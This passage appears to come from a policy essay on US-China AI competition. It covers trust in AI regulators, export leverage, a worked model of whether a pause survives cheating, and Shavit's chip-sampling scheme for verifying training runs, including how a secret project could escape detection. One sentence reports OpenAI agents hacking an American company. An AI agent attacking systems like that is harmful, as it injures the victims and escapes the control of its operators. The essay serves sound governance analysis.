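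Neither the United States nor China is widely trusted abroad to regulate AI. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, including the United States but not China, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 27% trusted China and 53% trusted the European Union. Low trust makes it harder for Washington or Beijing to claim that it acts on the world's behalf, although trusting a government to regulate AI is different from consenting to the risks it takes.

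Other governments can raise the issue at the UN but can't decide it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue open to every member state, but neither can stop a company or a country from training a model. VOA reported that in Shenzhen, Trump again rejected "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI.

A few countries outside the rivalry have more influence than the others. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips need. The Dutch and South Korean governments could demand safety commitments in return for continued exports. Kenya and Brazil have no comparable leverage, although their people face the same risk of extinction.

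### The problem of verification

The strongest reason officials give for refusing to slow down is that if one country holds back and the other secretly continues, the first may lose its lead and still face the catastrophe it hoped to prevent. Officials can make this argument while accepting that the danger is real. Many Americans share the concern. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI.

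The worked case shows how reliable an agreement would need to be. Suppose undetected cheating by the rival would raise the risk of catastrophe back to 15% and cut the honest state's chance of leading from 50% to 20%. If v is 0.9, holding back is still better than racing as long as the chance of such cheating is below about 58%. That limit falls to about 28% if v is 0.8 and about 5% if v is 0.7. The governments that most fear a rival's victory therefore need the strongest verification, and they are also likely to find it hardest to trust the inspectors' results.

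Training the most powerful models requires many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how the chips had been used. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the part of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of its training runs. Inspectors would choose chips at random, compare their records with the log and repeat short parts of the training to check that the log was accurate.

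Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret run used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But this works only if the saved records are reliable and the inspectors know where all the chips are. They would also need to track chips from the factory so that a government could not keep a hidden stock.

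Better algorithms could make the task harder, and Shavit's method cannot detect a country copying a stolen model instead of training its own. Other proposals add staff interviews, whistle-blower protection and ordinary intelligence gathering. A large secret project would have to evade all these methods, but each would also let foreign inspectors or spies see valuable and militarily sensitive work.

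Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside companies could be a first step toward an international agreement, because it would test whether outsiders can monitor a developer without leaking its secrets. But Beijing would also have to trust reports from evaluators in American companies, and Washington would need similar access in China, and neither government has accepted these conditions.

The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would be even harder to check. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether an officer approved an attack or merely watched a machine order it. Both sides may still keep to the understanding for decisions where each fears losing control of its own weapons. They are least likely to do so where a few seconds' delay could decide a battle.

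A government with a comfortable lead can also pause without perfect verification. Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. If they are right, a pause of several months would not put China ahead. Officials could answer that Chinese models are closer to American ones than Chinese chips are, and that a pause might be hard to end. They should then say how large the lead is and how much a given pause would shrink it.

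Bessent also argues that the United States should stay ahead because American models are the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, although OpenAI's own agents had hacked an American company four months earlier. A lead may help the United States defend itself against foreign systems, but it also means American companies will be the first to test whether they can control the most powerful models.
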